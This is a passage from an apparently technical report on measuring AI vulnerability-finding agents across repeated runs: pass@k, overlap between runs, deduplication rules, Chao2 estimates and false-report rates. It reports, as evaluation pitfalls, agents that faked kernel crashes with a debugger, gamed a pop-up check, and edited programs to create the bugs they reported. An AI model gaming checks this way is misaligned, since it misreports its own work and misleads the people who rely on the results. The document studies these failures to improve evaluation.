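| Reproduced in the second run | 52 |
| Reproduced in both | 45 |
| Only in the first | 11 |
| Only in the second | 7 |
| Reproduced in at least one | 63 |

Although the two totals are close, 18 of the 100 outcomes changed between runs. If every vulnerability had the average hit rate of 54 percent, the two runs together would have reproduced about 79 of them at least once, instead of 63. Hit rates clearly differed between vulnerabilities, partly because of the type of flaw. In the first run, the agent reproduced 29 percent of the flaws that depend on the timing of concurrent events and 64 percent of the others.

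Pu and colleagues then re-ran only the vulnerabilities that had failed twice. A third attempt reproduced one more, bringing the total to 64, and further attempts added none. They concluded that success converges after three runs. Re-running only the failures is a sound way to count the vulnerabilities the agent has ever reproduced, since one success is enough to be counted. The conclusion is reasonable for vulnerabilities with moderate hit rates, but a few more rounds give little evidence about rare successes. If the remaining 36 each had a hit rate of 2 percent, a round of 36 runs would reproduce none of them almost half the time.

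Differences between bugs also affect how a researcher should spend a budget. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance of true rates between tasks + average run-to-run variance) / number of tasks

More runs per task reduce only the run-to-run part of the error. In the ten-bug example with 100 runs per bug, run-to-run noise contributes a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the choice of bugs contributes about 8. To estimate how the model does on bugs in general, testing another ten bugs would therefore help a lot, while another thousand runs on the same ten would barely help. This assumes that the bugs are a random sample of the kind of interest, which benchmark bugs seldom are. If a researcher cares only about those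 ten bugs, the 8-point error does not apply, and more runs are the better choice.

### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that runs don't affect one another and that no shared event affects several at once. The second assumption failed in Erdem's experiment. Anthropic's servers became overloaded during the 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, and the resulting errors cut 39 of them short. Each of the other 61 broke into all three services on the target machine.

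The 61 percent success rate therefore depends on the outage as much as on the model. At that rate, the formula gives a pass@5 of 99 percent, which would be about right for five runs on five different days, but five runs launched together during an outage would probably all fail. An early draft of the paper classified the errors as model refusals, and Erdem found the mistake only by going through the full logs.

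Runs can also share saved data. Erdem did not clear the cache of sqlmap, a tool that tests websites for database flaws, so 398 of the 400 runs reused results from earlier ones. Erdem estimates that this saved each run 5 to 30 seconds at one step and changed little else. A cache or notes file that contained the answer would be far more damaging, because every run after the first success would be an easy hit. In a harness like Slice, if a shared filtering stage discarded the right candidate and every run reused its output, every run would miss the bug.

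Some systems tell each new attempt what the previous ones tried, which deliberately makes the attempts dependent. This may well find bugs faster than independent runs, but the formula no longer applies. To estimate the success rate, the researcher would have to repeat the entire sequence of attempts from a fresh start and count how many sequences succeed.

Stopping at the first hit and reporting "one success in N runs" overstates the hit rate on average, because lucky early hits produce very high figures. With a true rate of 8 percent, the average reported rate would be about 22 percent. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this.

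### Extrapolating beyond the runs made

The unbiased estimator works only for k up to n because it requires choosing k runs from the n observed, so 100 runs can't give an estimate for k = 200. The simple formula works for any k, but it magnifies any error in the hit rate, as in the earlier range of 42 to 1,300 runs. The shape of the curve is another difficulty when there are several bugs.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew attention to these curves by sampling up to 10,000 answers per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The share of problems solved often rose so smoothly that they could fit a simple power-law formula to it, so people may be tempted to use the formula to predict results for even more attempts.

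The average curve is smooth even though, for any single problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially with more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to the mix of problems. Easy problems are solved early, harder ones later, and a long tail of very hard ones keeps the average rising slowly. How the curve continues therefore depends on the hit rates of the hardest problems, and a small number of runs gives the least information about those rates.

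Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a straight line to the logarithms goes wrong. The estimates for different k come from the same runs, so they share the same errors, and the trend at small k may not hold at large k. They instead fit a beta distribution to the hit rates of all the problems and calculate pass@k from that, while giving most of the runs to the hardest problems. This method's predictions came much closer to results from 10,000 actual attempts per problem.

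I would still be careful about using this method for vulnerabilities. It assumes that every problem has a hit rate above zero, so its predicted pass@k always reaches 100 percent eventually. But a bug whose essential code lies outside the files in the prompt may have a hit rate of zero in practice. The method also needs many problems to fit a distribution, and a test like Heelan's has only one.

An early security test shows that a plateau can also mislead. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero described Naptime, a harness that gives a model a code browser, a debugger and a Python interpreter. They reported results at 1, 10 and 20 independent attempts on artificial memory-corruption problems. Scores had stopped rising by 20 attempts with a single prompt and no tools, but were still rising with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, went from 0.53 at 20 attempts to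 0.67 at 40.

### Any run, every run or one chosen run

A bug hunter usually needs only one success, but a company that scans each new version of its software once needs the scan to work every time. The relevant measure for the company is the probability that all k runs succeed, often written pass^k. For one bug it equals p^k. From n runs with c successes, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs, so the estimated chance that two runs both find it is about 0.6 percent.

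The two measures can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 office tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89 percent of the tasks, the highest rate of any model, but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.60 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for single runs and second for succeeding every time.

Averaging first also gives the wrong pass^k, but the estimate is too low rather than too high. On *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of the security of AI agents, the average score was 72.2 percent for one run and 59.6 percent when all five runs had to succeed. Raising 72.2 percent to the fifth power would have predicted 20 percent. The actual score was higher because the agents passed some tasks almost every time.

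In a third situation, the system makes k attempts but can submit only one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k answers. One version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of their problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one answer passed the tests for 77.5 percent of problems. When the system had to submit the one answer of the 100 to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent. Brown and colleagues found that the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it widened with more attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, while the best methods for choosing an answer without a checker improved only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

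pass@k is meaningful only if successes can be verified. In vulnerability research, the evidence of success is often a crash, and Glazunov and Brand made automatic verification one of their design principles. But their test programs contained a check that stopped the program whenever it met an unexpected character, and models could trigger this "crash" without finding the intended flaw. Removing the check cut GPT-4 Turbo's score at 20 attempts from 0.76 to 0.55. Pu and colleagues counted any kernel crash as a success. When they inspected their main model's successes by hand, they found four cases in which agents had tried to fake the crash by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly.

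CVE-Bench has a looser criterion. Its grader checks whether the attack achieved one of eight results, such as logging in as the administrator, but not which flaw made it possible. In one test, an agent given a description of one database flaw got in through a different, easier one on the login page. The resulting score is a fair measure of whether an agent can break into the application, but not a hit rate for the 40 listed vulnerabilities.

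In Heelan's first test, the person checking o3's answers already knew about the Kerberos bug. The 58 percent for pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers describes the bug correctly. A researcher who didn't know about the bug would have the same chance of receiving a correct report, but would have to pick it out from the false ones, which also accumulate as k grows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem for programs checked by incomplete tests, which extra attempts can't make more accurate. When they assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

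## Counting distinct bugs across runs

pass@k needs a known target, which an open-ended search doesn't have. A researcher can still measure how many distinct findings all the runs produced together, how much the runs agree, and how many new findings each extra run adds.

### Union, overlap and the saturation curve

Suppose one run reports bugs A, B, C and D, and another reports C, D and E. Their union is the five distinct bugs reported across both runs, and two of those bugs appear in both. The Jaccard index is the number of shared bugs divided by the size of the union, here 2/5, or 0.4. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. GPT-5.5's two runs on the same production codebase found 91 and 82 confirmed flaws, with 62 in common, so the union is 111 and the Jaccard index is 0.56.

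The index also depends on the length of the lists. If one run reports 10 bugs and another reports the same 10 plus 90 more, the index is 0.1, so a researcher should also publish the size of each list. For more than two runs, the index can be averaged over all pairs. The share of findings that appear in every run is easier to explain, but an extra run can never raise it, so a figure from five runs is not comparable with one from ten.

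A model can find the same number of bugs in every run without finding the same bugs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability, using five prompts, and repeated the test three times. Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw in 7 of the 20 plugin-and-prompt combinations in each round, but in about half of the combinations it succeeded in some rounds and failed in others. Gemini 3.1 gave the same result all three times in 95 percent of combinations, partly because it kept missing the same flaws.

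A saturation curve shows how the number of distinct findings grows with the number of runs. Its shape depends on the order of the runs, because a first run with many findings leaves fewer new ones for later runs to add. Researchers therefore average over every possible choice of k runs. For each finding, the unbiased pass@k estimator gives the chance that at least one of k randomly drawn runs includes it. The sum of these chances over all findings is the expected number of distinct findings in k runs.

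### What counts as the same bug

All these measures depend on the rule for deciding whether two reports describe the same bug. Fuzzing researchers faced this problem early because a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing inputs for a single bug.

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how badly two popular rules can miscount bugs. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names from C++ code, and used its developers' later fixes to match crashes to bugs. They built 812 versions of the program and ran every crashing input on each. If an input stopped crashing after a particular fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix removed.

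| Rule for treating two crashes as one bug | Resulting count |
|---|---:|
| The inputs exercise the same branches of the code | 57,044 |
| The stack traces have the same top three functions | 595 |
| The same fix stops both crashes | 9 |

A stack trace lists the functions that were active when the program crashed, starting with the innermost. In an example from the paper, one function corrupts some text, and the program crashes two calls later when it tries to print that text. Comparing five functions also includes the faulty function's callers, so the same bug is counted twice if two parts of the program can trigger it. Comparing only two leaves out the faulty function, so this bug is merged with any other that corrupts the same text. In the cxxfilt test, about 16 percent of the three-function traces belonged to more than one bug. One bug shared all its traces with other bugs, so deduplication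 could have dropped it from the count.

The counting rule can also change which tool appears better. Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with its variant AFLFast. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for crashes that AI models trigger. It identifies each crash by the type of error and up to three function names, and counts a crash only if it gives the same result three times. The paper accepts that one defect may count several times, because analyzing every crash by hand would be impractical. In a challenge built on the PDF library PDFBox, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model produced eight distinct crashes and the much stronger Opus 4.8 produced four. Haiku may have found more bugs or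 reached the same bug by more routes. The benchmark limits the effect on scores by counting at most three crashes per challenge.

Many AI reports are text with no stack trace, so researchers often compare the file and line number instead. This can also overcount or undercount bugs. Two runs may describe the same use-after-free, but one may cite the line that frees the memory and the other the line that uses it. Several flaws may also share a line. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned WordPress and found that their database had merged five reports because they pointed to the same file and line. They corrected the total to 18.

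Counting by root cause avoids these errors but takes more work. A new bug has no fix yet, so a reviewer has to write one and check which demonstrations it stops, or judge from the code. Real fixes need checking too. Klees and colleagues had to split one batch of changes into five separate bug fixes. A sensible compromise is to group reports by location, then have a reviewer determine the root causes before anyone publishes a count.

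### Ten scans of the Pillow library

Wu and colleagues at IBM built a harness that turns the fixes for past CVEs into search rules. Ordinary software finds the places in a program that match a rule, and a language model judges whether each place contains a bug. The team ran the harness ten times on the same old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, judged the same 8,115 places each time, so the differences between runs came almost entirely from its verdicts.

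Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 locations. Together they reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one.

| Number of runs | Expected distinct locations | Share of the ten-run union |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

The last row is 100 percent by definition, as it is for pass@k when k equals n. A second run added 32 new locations on average. The tenth added only 5.5, because there were 55 locations that only one run found, an average of 5.5 per run. At an average of $161 per run, each new location cost about $5 in the second run and $29 in the tenth.

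The model gave 93.1 percent of the candidates the same verdict in all ten runs, but most of those were places it rejected every time. Measuring agreement over all candidates can make these runs look very consistent because easy negatives dominate the result. A false-positive rate calculated over lines of code has the same weakness.

The verdicts also tended to change together within batches. The harness gave the model small batches of candidates from the same file, and all 509 candidates that flipped between "bug" and "false positive" came from 153 of the 1,345 batches. A run's 134 findings therefore provide far fewer than 134 independent pieces of evidence.

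This version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. Only five of the 21 reached the model, because the search rules missed 14 and a filter removed two. Of those five, repeated runs found most of the ones a typical run missed, but no number of reruns would have found the other 16.

### Estimating what the runs missed

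Ecologists who set traps in a forest also want to know how many species they haven't caught. If many species turned up in only one trap, there are probably others that turned up in none. *STADS* (2018) applied this idea to fuzzing by treating each kind of program behavior as a species. One of its tools, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next test reveals something new. In the Pillow scans, 55 locations turned up in only one of the ten runs, so the same reasoning predicts about 5.5 (55/10) new locations in an eleventh.

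*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the framework doesn't depend on the programming language or the technique that generates the tests. It can therefore also handle repeated runs of a language model, if the runs are independent.

Wu and colleagues used an estimator called Chao2 to predict how many locations the harness would report if they kept running it:

estimated total = S + (m − 1)/m × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

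Here S is the number of distinct findings so far, m is the number of runs, Q₁ is the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, and Q₂ is the number that appeared in exactly two. For Pillow, S is 243, m is 10 and Q₁ is 55. The published estimate of about 302 implies that Q₂ was about 23. The calculation is then:

1. Square Q₁: 55² = 3,025.
2. Divide by twice Q₂: 3,025 / 46 = 65.8.
3. Multiply by 9/10 to adjust for the number of runs: 59.2.
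4. Add the findings already seen: 243 + 59.2 = 302.

The formula follows from the hit rates in the previous section. If every finding has the same hit rate p, the binomial distribution gives the expected number that appear in none, one or two of m runs. Dividing the square of the "one" count by the "two" count cancels p and leaves the "none" count, apart from the constants in the formula. Hit rates clearly differed here, which makes the "none" count larger than the formula gives, so the estimate is a noisy lower bound. Five more findings in Q₂ would give 292, and five fewer would give 319.

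On this estimate, ten runs found about 80 percent of the reportable locations. Three runs found about 61 percent, rather than the 75.8 percent in the table.

But the 302 are locations that this harness would report, not vulnerabilities in Pillow. Wu and colleagues stopped these runs before testing any finding, and Chao2 counts a rare mistake the same way as a rare bug. Suppose the model had also reported 30 nonexistent flaws, each in a different place and in only one run. Q₁ would rise to 85 and the estimate from 302 to 414, even though the code contained no more bugs. The estimate also leaves out the 16 known vulnerabilities that never reached the model. To estimate the number of remaining bugs, a researcher should check the findings first and apply the formula only to the valid ones. Even then, the result covers only bugs that the harness can find.

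### Using recurrence as a filter

Checking findings is expensive, so one option is to run the search several times and keep only the findings that recur. Results from the security company Snyk seem to support this. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each, and compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, the company's own static analyzer.

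| Claude's findings | Distinct findings | Found in all five runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matched a Snyk Code finding | 158 | 134 (85%) |
| Did not match one | 161 | 22 (14%) |

The 158 is larger than 44 because the study counts each configuration separately. Eighty of the unmatched findings appeared in only one run. Keeping only findings that appeared in all five runs would raise the matched share from 50 to 86 percent but require four extra scans.

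Part of this gap comes from the counting rules. A finding matched the reference if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. Unmatched findings had to agree on type, file and line to count as the same. If a model reported the same issue two lines apart in two runs, a matched finding would count as repeated, while an unmatched one would count as two findings that each appeared once. Using the same rule for both groups would probably narrow the gap.

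An unmatched finding isn't necessarily false, either. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Snyk Code had missed it, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. Keeping only findings that recur removes random errors, but it doesn't remove a misreading that the model repeats in every run.

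The filter would also discard rare discoveries. At o3's 8 percent hit rate on the Kerberos bug, ten runs have a 57 percent chance of reporting it at least once but only a 19 percent chance of reporting it at least twice. In the Pillow scans, ten runs together found four known vulnerabilities, but a typical run reported only one. At most one of the four can have appeared in every run, so a rule requiring a bug to appear in all ten would have discarded at least three real vulnerabilities.

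Wu and colleagues found that a single run can help predict which findings will recur, because several rules sometimes flag the same location. When the model judged more than one of these candidates to be a bug, 73 percent of the locations turned up in all ten runs, compared with 15.8 percent when only one judgment supported the finding. This still predicts whether a finding will recur, not whether it is a real bug. Both signals are most useful for deciding which reports to check first, since a bug that rarely turns up may still be found if its report is ranked low rather than deleted.

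### Three models on the same code

If one model repeats its own mistakes, agreement between different models might be better evidence that a bug is real. In November 2026, the security company Echo published a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 (from the company Z.ai) and Claude Mythos 5.1 each searched three popular open-source projects in the same harness. Echo's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports 446 initial findings and 121 distinct issues after filtering. Of these issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

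According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable code, documented behavior and false positives in the same step. The drop from 446 to 121 therefore does not measure duplication alone. The remaining 121 were still "potential" issues. Echo sent the 55 that the models had rated High or Critical for automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at High severity.

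Agreement between models was poor evidence here that a finding was valid. Before filtering, all three models had eight findings in common, and Echo's filter removed seven of them. Eight is a small number, but keeping only the unanimous findings would have lost 120 of the 121 issues.

Echo concludes that relying on one model is risky because each finds different flaws. It benefits from this conclusion because it sells a service that runs several models. The overlap was small, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.09 if the three lists were about equally long. But two runs of the same model also produce different results, so measuring how much of the difference between the lists comes from the choice of model would require the overlap between repeated runs of each model on these projects.

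Wu and colleagues' data include such a comparison, with a very different result. The locations reported by two gpt-5-mini runs on Pillow had an average Jaccard index of about 0.62. One run covered 72 to 78 percent of the locations that each of three newer OpenAI models reported, about the same share as it covered of another gpt-5-mini run's locations. Ten runs together covered 97 to 99 percent, so most of the apparent difference between models disappeared with repetition. Five gpt-5-mini runs also cost less than one GPT-5.5 run ($805 against about $900) and reported more locations (208 against 127).

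The harness probably explains much of the contrast with Echo's result. Every model in the Pillow test judged the same list of candidates, so they could disagree only about verdicts, whereas models that choose where to look may also read different code. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on Pillow, its findings recurred much less often than those of their own harness.

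A more open-ended search may therefore gain more from a second model. In SRLabs' *beyond fable*, four models tested on two codebases together found many more categories of vulnerability than any one of them. Claude did best at reasoning about architecture, for example, and GLM-5 at tracing data through a program. Similarly, Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues on theoretical grounds that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year.

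Chao2 isn't suitable for Echo's counts, although it would give an estimate of 288. The formula assumes that runs are repeated samples from the same process, but Echo's counts come from three different models.

### The rising cost of new bugs

The number of new bugs found also levels off in fuzzing, as it did in the Pillow scans. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the timestamps of real runs and assumed perfect coordination, so real fuzzing would need more machines than they estimated.

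As with the pass@k curves, this happens because hit rates vary from bug to bug. Extra machines mostly find the easy bugs again, and each remaining bug takes many more attempts to find.

The Pillow results follow almost the same pattern. Going from one run to two added 32 locations, and going from five to ten added 35. A curve that adds 33 locations with every doubling stays within three locations of every value in the table. If this continued, the union would pass Chao2's estimate of 302 after about 34 runs and keep growing. It would have to level off eventually, because the harness supplies only 8,115 candidates, but ten runs are too few to tell where. Chao2 gives a lower bound, so the two extrapolations don't contradict each other.

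Rare bugs are also why tools need to be compared over many runs. Every run in the cxxfilt experiment found the same three of the nine bugs, and none found more than five others. On another program, Klees and colleagues saw one AFL run produce just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run produce about 800. Those two runs alone would favor AFL, but over 30 runs of each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

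*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers, 17 of which didn't mention the number of trials and had probably run only one. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) summarizes the earlier paper's advice as 30 trials of 24 hours each, with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one tool's results tend to be higher than the other's without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. None of the studies it lists ran 30 trials.

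When the AI studies in this section measured repeatability, they made three to ten runs per configuration. Price is a likely reason they didn't make more. At Wu and colleagues' average costs, 30 scans of Pillow would come to about $4,800 with gpt-5-mini and $27,000 with GPT-5.5.

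## Measuring false reports

Ten runs at o3's 8 percent hit rate have a 57 percent chance of finding the Kerberos bug, but pass@10 doesn't count the false reports those runs also produce. Heelan counted 28 false reports in the 100 runs that gave the 8 percent rate. If each came from a different run, the chance of at least one false report in ten runs is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96 percent.

| Runs | Chance of a correct report | Chance of a false report | Expected false reports |
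|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 57% | 96% | 2.8 |
| 28 | 90% | over 99.9% | 7.8 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 28 |

With 8 true reports and 28 false ones, a reviewer has to read 4.5 reports on average for each true one. Precision is 22 percent and the false-report rate is 78 percent. Extra runs don't change these shares on average, because both counts grow in proportion to the number of runs.

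Deduplication can lower the share of findings that are valid. All eight correct reports describe one bug, while the 28 false ones may describe 28 different mistakes. If so, the 100 runs produced one valid finding among 29, or 3.4 percent, and each further run that added a new false finding would lower that share.

### The base-rate effect

Heelan also knew that the code he showed o3 contained the bug. Suppose a researcher instead splits a program into 100 equal pieces, only one of which contains the bug, and runs o3 100 times on each. If clean code draws false reports at the same rate of 28 per 100 runs, the researcher receives 8 true reports and 2,800 false ones. Precision falls from 22 percent to about 0.3 percent even though o3 is as good as before, and the researcher has to read 351 reports on average for each true one.

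Doctors face the same problem when they test for rare diseases. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a set of slides from the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a test that is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases.

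The precision estimate depends heavily on the assumption about clean code, which nobody has tested for o3. The model may have made some of its 28 false reports because the code around the real bug looked suspicious. If clean pieces drew false reports at a tenth of the rate Heelan observed, precision would be about 2.6 percent. For half of all reports to be true, the rate over the whole program would have to fall to 0.08 false reports per 100 runs, or 1/350 of the observed rate.

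Checking each report helps, but the check must be very accurate if the bug is rare. A check that passes 90 percent of true reports and 5 percent of false ones would cut the 2,808 reports to about 7 true and 140 false, for a precision of 5 percent. A second check of the same quality would raise precision to 48 percent if its errors were independent of the first check's.

The base rate also changes over time. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the first AI tools to scan curl led to more fixes than Mythos did because they had many more, and easier, bugs to find. A model that scans a well-searched program can therefore have lower precision than its predecessor without being worse.

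### What counts as a false report

Two people can publish very different false-positive rates for the same reports. In November 2026, for example, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that the maintainers judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs, and 1 to be completely wrong. The fix proposed in that last report would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw the report described.

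| Which findings count as valid | Valid, of 45 | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities only | 5 | 11% |
| Vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs | 41 | 91% |
| Everything except the completely wrong one | 44 | 98% |

The 11 percent figure is the right one for this report's definition of a valid bug, while the 91 percent figure is more useful for judging whether the model invents problems. curl had also decided to stop treating the most unlikely low-severity problems as vulnerabilities, so more of the same 45 reports would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

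Duplicates can change the rate just as much. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, searched its own code with a harness it describes in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). After validation, it had 13,841 findings, including some from a second harness. An agent removed 5,442 as duplicates, and another 1,154 were in the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on.

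If duplicates count as failures, 52 percent of the reports in the pool were valid. Excluding them gives 86 percent. Counting them as valid gives 92 percent, assuming each one repeats an actionable finding. A maintainer who has to read every copy might reasonably prefer the first figure, while someone studying the model's accuracy would prefer one of the others.

The rate of false reports also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Cloudflare's harness produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 survived validation. The other 42 percent include duplicates, findings that still needed a person to reproduce them, and bugs that Cloudflare sent through a different process, so they can't all be counted as false. Cloudflare also tunes its searching agents to over-report, in case several minor weaknesses combine into an attack, so a low survival rate at this stage is partly intentional.

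Measuring precision requires a rule for unresolved reports. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 of 100 reports, reject 20 and can't settle the other 20. Precision is 75 percent if they drop the unsettled reports and 60 percent if they count them as not valid. Dropping them could overstate precision, because vague reports are harder to settle than clear ones and may also be wrong more often.

Flaws that no attacker can reach are harder to classify. Cloudflare has an agent look up how each service runs in production, then separates bugs that an attacker could exploit now from those that are real but dormant. A researcher scanning an open-source library can't do this, because thousands of unknown programs may use it in different ways. The best solution is to report reachable and unreachable flaws separately.

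### What each kind of check misses

Running the program with a memory-error detector gives the most impressive results. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real. They credit AddressSanitizer, which they consider a perfect way to separate real memory bugs from hallucinations.

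But most of the 112 bugs were not known to be vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to submit all its crashing inputs in bulk, including those Anthropic wasn't sure mattered for security. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) likewise reports more than 100 fixed bugs, 22 of them security flaws. If each vulnerability corresponds to one report, precision was 100 percent for bugs and about 20 percent for vulnerabilities.

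The detector also catches only some kinds of vulnerability. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented 14 of them. A search that accepts only memory errors would probably miss most of the other 67.

XBOW builds separate checks for several other kinds of flaw. Its agents attack web applications, and ordinary code rather than a model decides whether an attack worked. One method is to plant a canary, a long random string, in a place that no attacker should be able to read. If the agent returns the string, it has broken in. For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The checking code sends both and measures the difference in response time.

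Dolan-Gavitt shows that the designer of a check can reduce false reports by accepting more missed bugs. To confirm that an agent can read any file on a server, XBOW could require a single request that returns the server's list of user accounts. This requirement is easy to satisfy but lets more false reports through. XBOW could instead require a script that returns any file the checker names. Such a script is much stronger evidence, but requiring it means rejecting some real flaws.

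Agents also found ways to cheat. To detect cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, one check opened a web address in a browser and looked for a pop-up message. XBOW had forgotten to restrict the type of address, so an agent submitted one that contained the pop-up command itself instead of attacking the target site. Random canaries resist this because an agent can't guess them. But an agent can sometimes retrieve a canary without exploiting a flaw, because many programs for home file servers deliberately let users read every file. The "zero false positives" in the talk's title is therefore too strong, given the limitations listed in the talk itself. It is also hard to check automatically for errors in an application's rules about who may do what.

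A second pass by a model works on any kind of flaw, but the evidence for it is weaker. In 2025, Dolan-Gavitt warned that just asking a model whether a vulnerability was real gave very high false-positive rates, but said this could change. Newer systems give the second model more to do. Cloudflare uses a different model from the one that searched, tells it to disprove each finding, and doesn't let it file new findings. Ordinary code first confirms that the cited files exist, and each finding needs a test that works on the original code. Cloudflare added this rule because agents sometimes edited the program to create the bug they reported.

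Cloudflare's rejection rate at validation fell from 40 to 11 percent, which the company attributes to giving the searching agents better background information. A more lenient validator would also lower the rate, so people would need to audit both accepted and rejected findings to confirm the company's explanation. Validation by a model also discards some real bugs, which go unnoticed unless a person samples the rejected findings. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many bugs it misses.

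Anthropic's harness ends with a Mythos agent that judges whether each report is real and interesting. The agent also rejects valid but trivial bugs, so a reader can't count every rejection as a false report. A later section covers a controlled test of self-review across 24 model configurations.

Human reviewers can weigh documentation, intended use and likely harm, which is how curl's team recognized three of Mythos's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities as documented behavior. They also change their minds. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, an email to a curl mailing list, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then retracting that decision because the flaw was "just a bug".

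### Why more runs cannot fix a weak check

Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 paper, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, argues that more attempts also produce more wrong answers that pass a check. It therefore argues against the common hope of making up for a weak model by sampling repeatedly and keeping only the answers that pass.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. Let a be the probability that a run produces a correct answer that passes the check, and s the probability that it produces any answer that passes. After N independent runs on the same task:

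chance of submitting a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision of the accepted answers, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore levels off at the precision of the accepted answers.

In Heelan's first test, with no check beyond o3's own decision to report a bug, a is 0.08 and s is about 0.36. The ceiling is 22 percent, and ten runs already reach it. Adding the invented check from earlier, which passes 90 percent of true reports and 5 percent of false ones, gives the following results:

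| Runs | At least one correct report | Correct submission, no check | Correct submission, with the check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 57% | 22% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 22% | 84% |

The check is slightly harmful for a single run because it sometimes rejects the right answer, but it helps greatly over a hundred runs. Beyond a hundred runs, only a better check would help, since the new maximum is 84 percent.

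A bug hunter can submit every accepted report instead of picking one. The ceiling then applies to the share of submitted reports that are valid, rather than to the chance of finding a bug. More runs still find more bugs, but the maintainer also receives the false reports.

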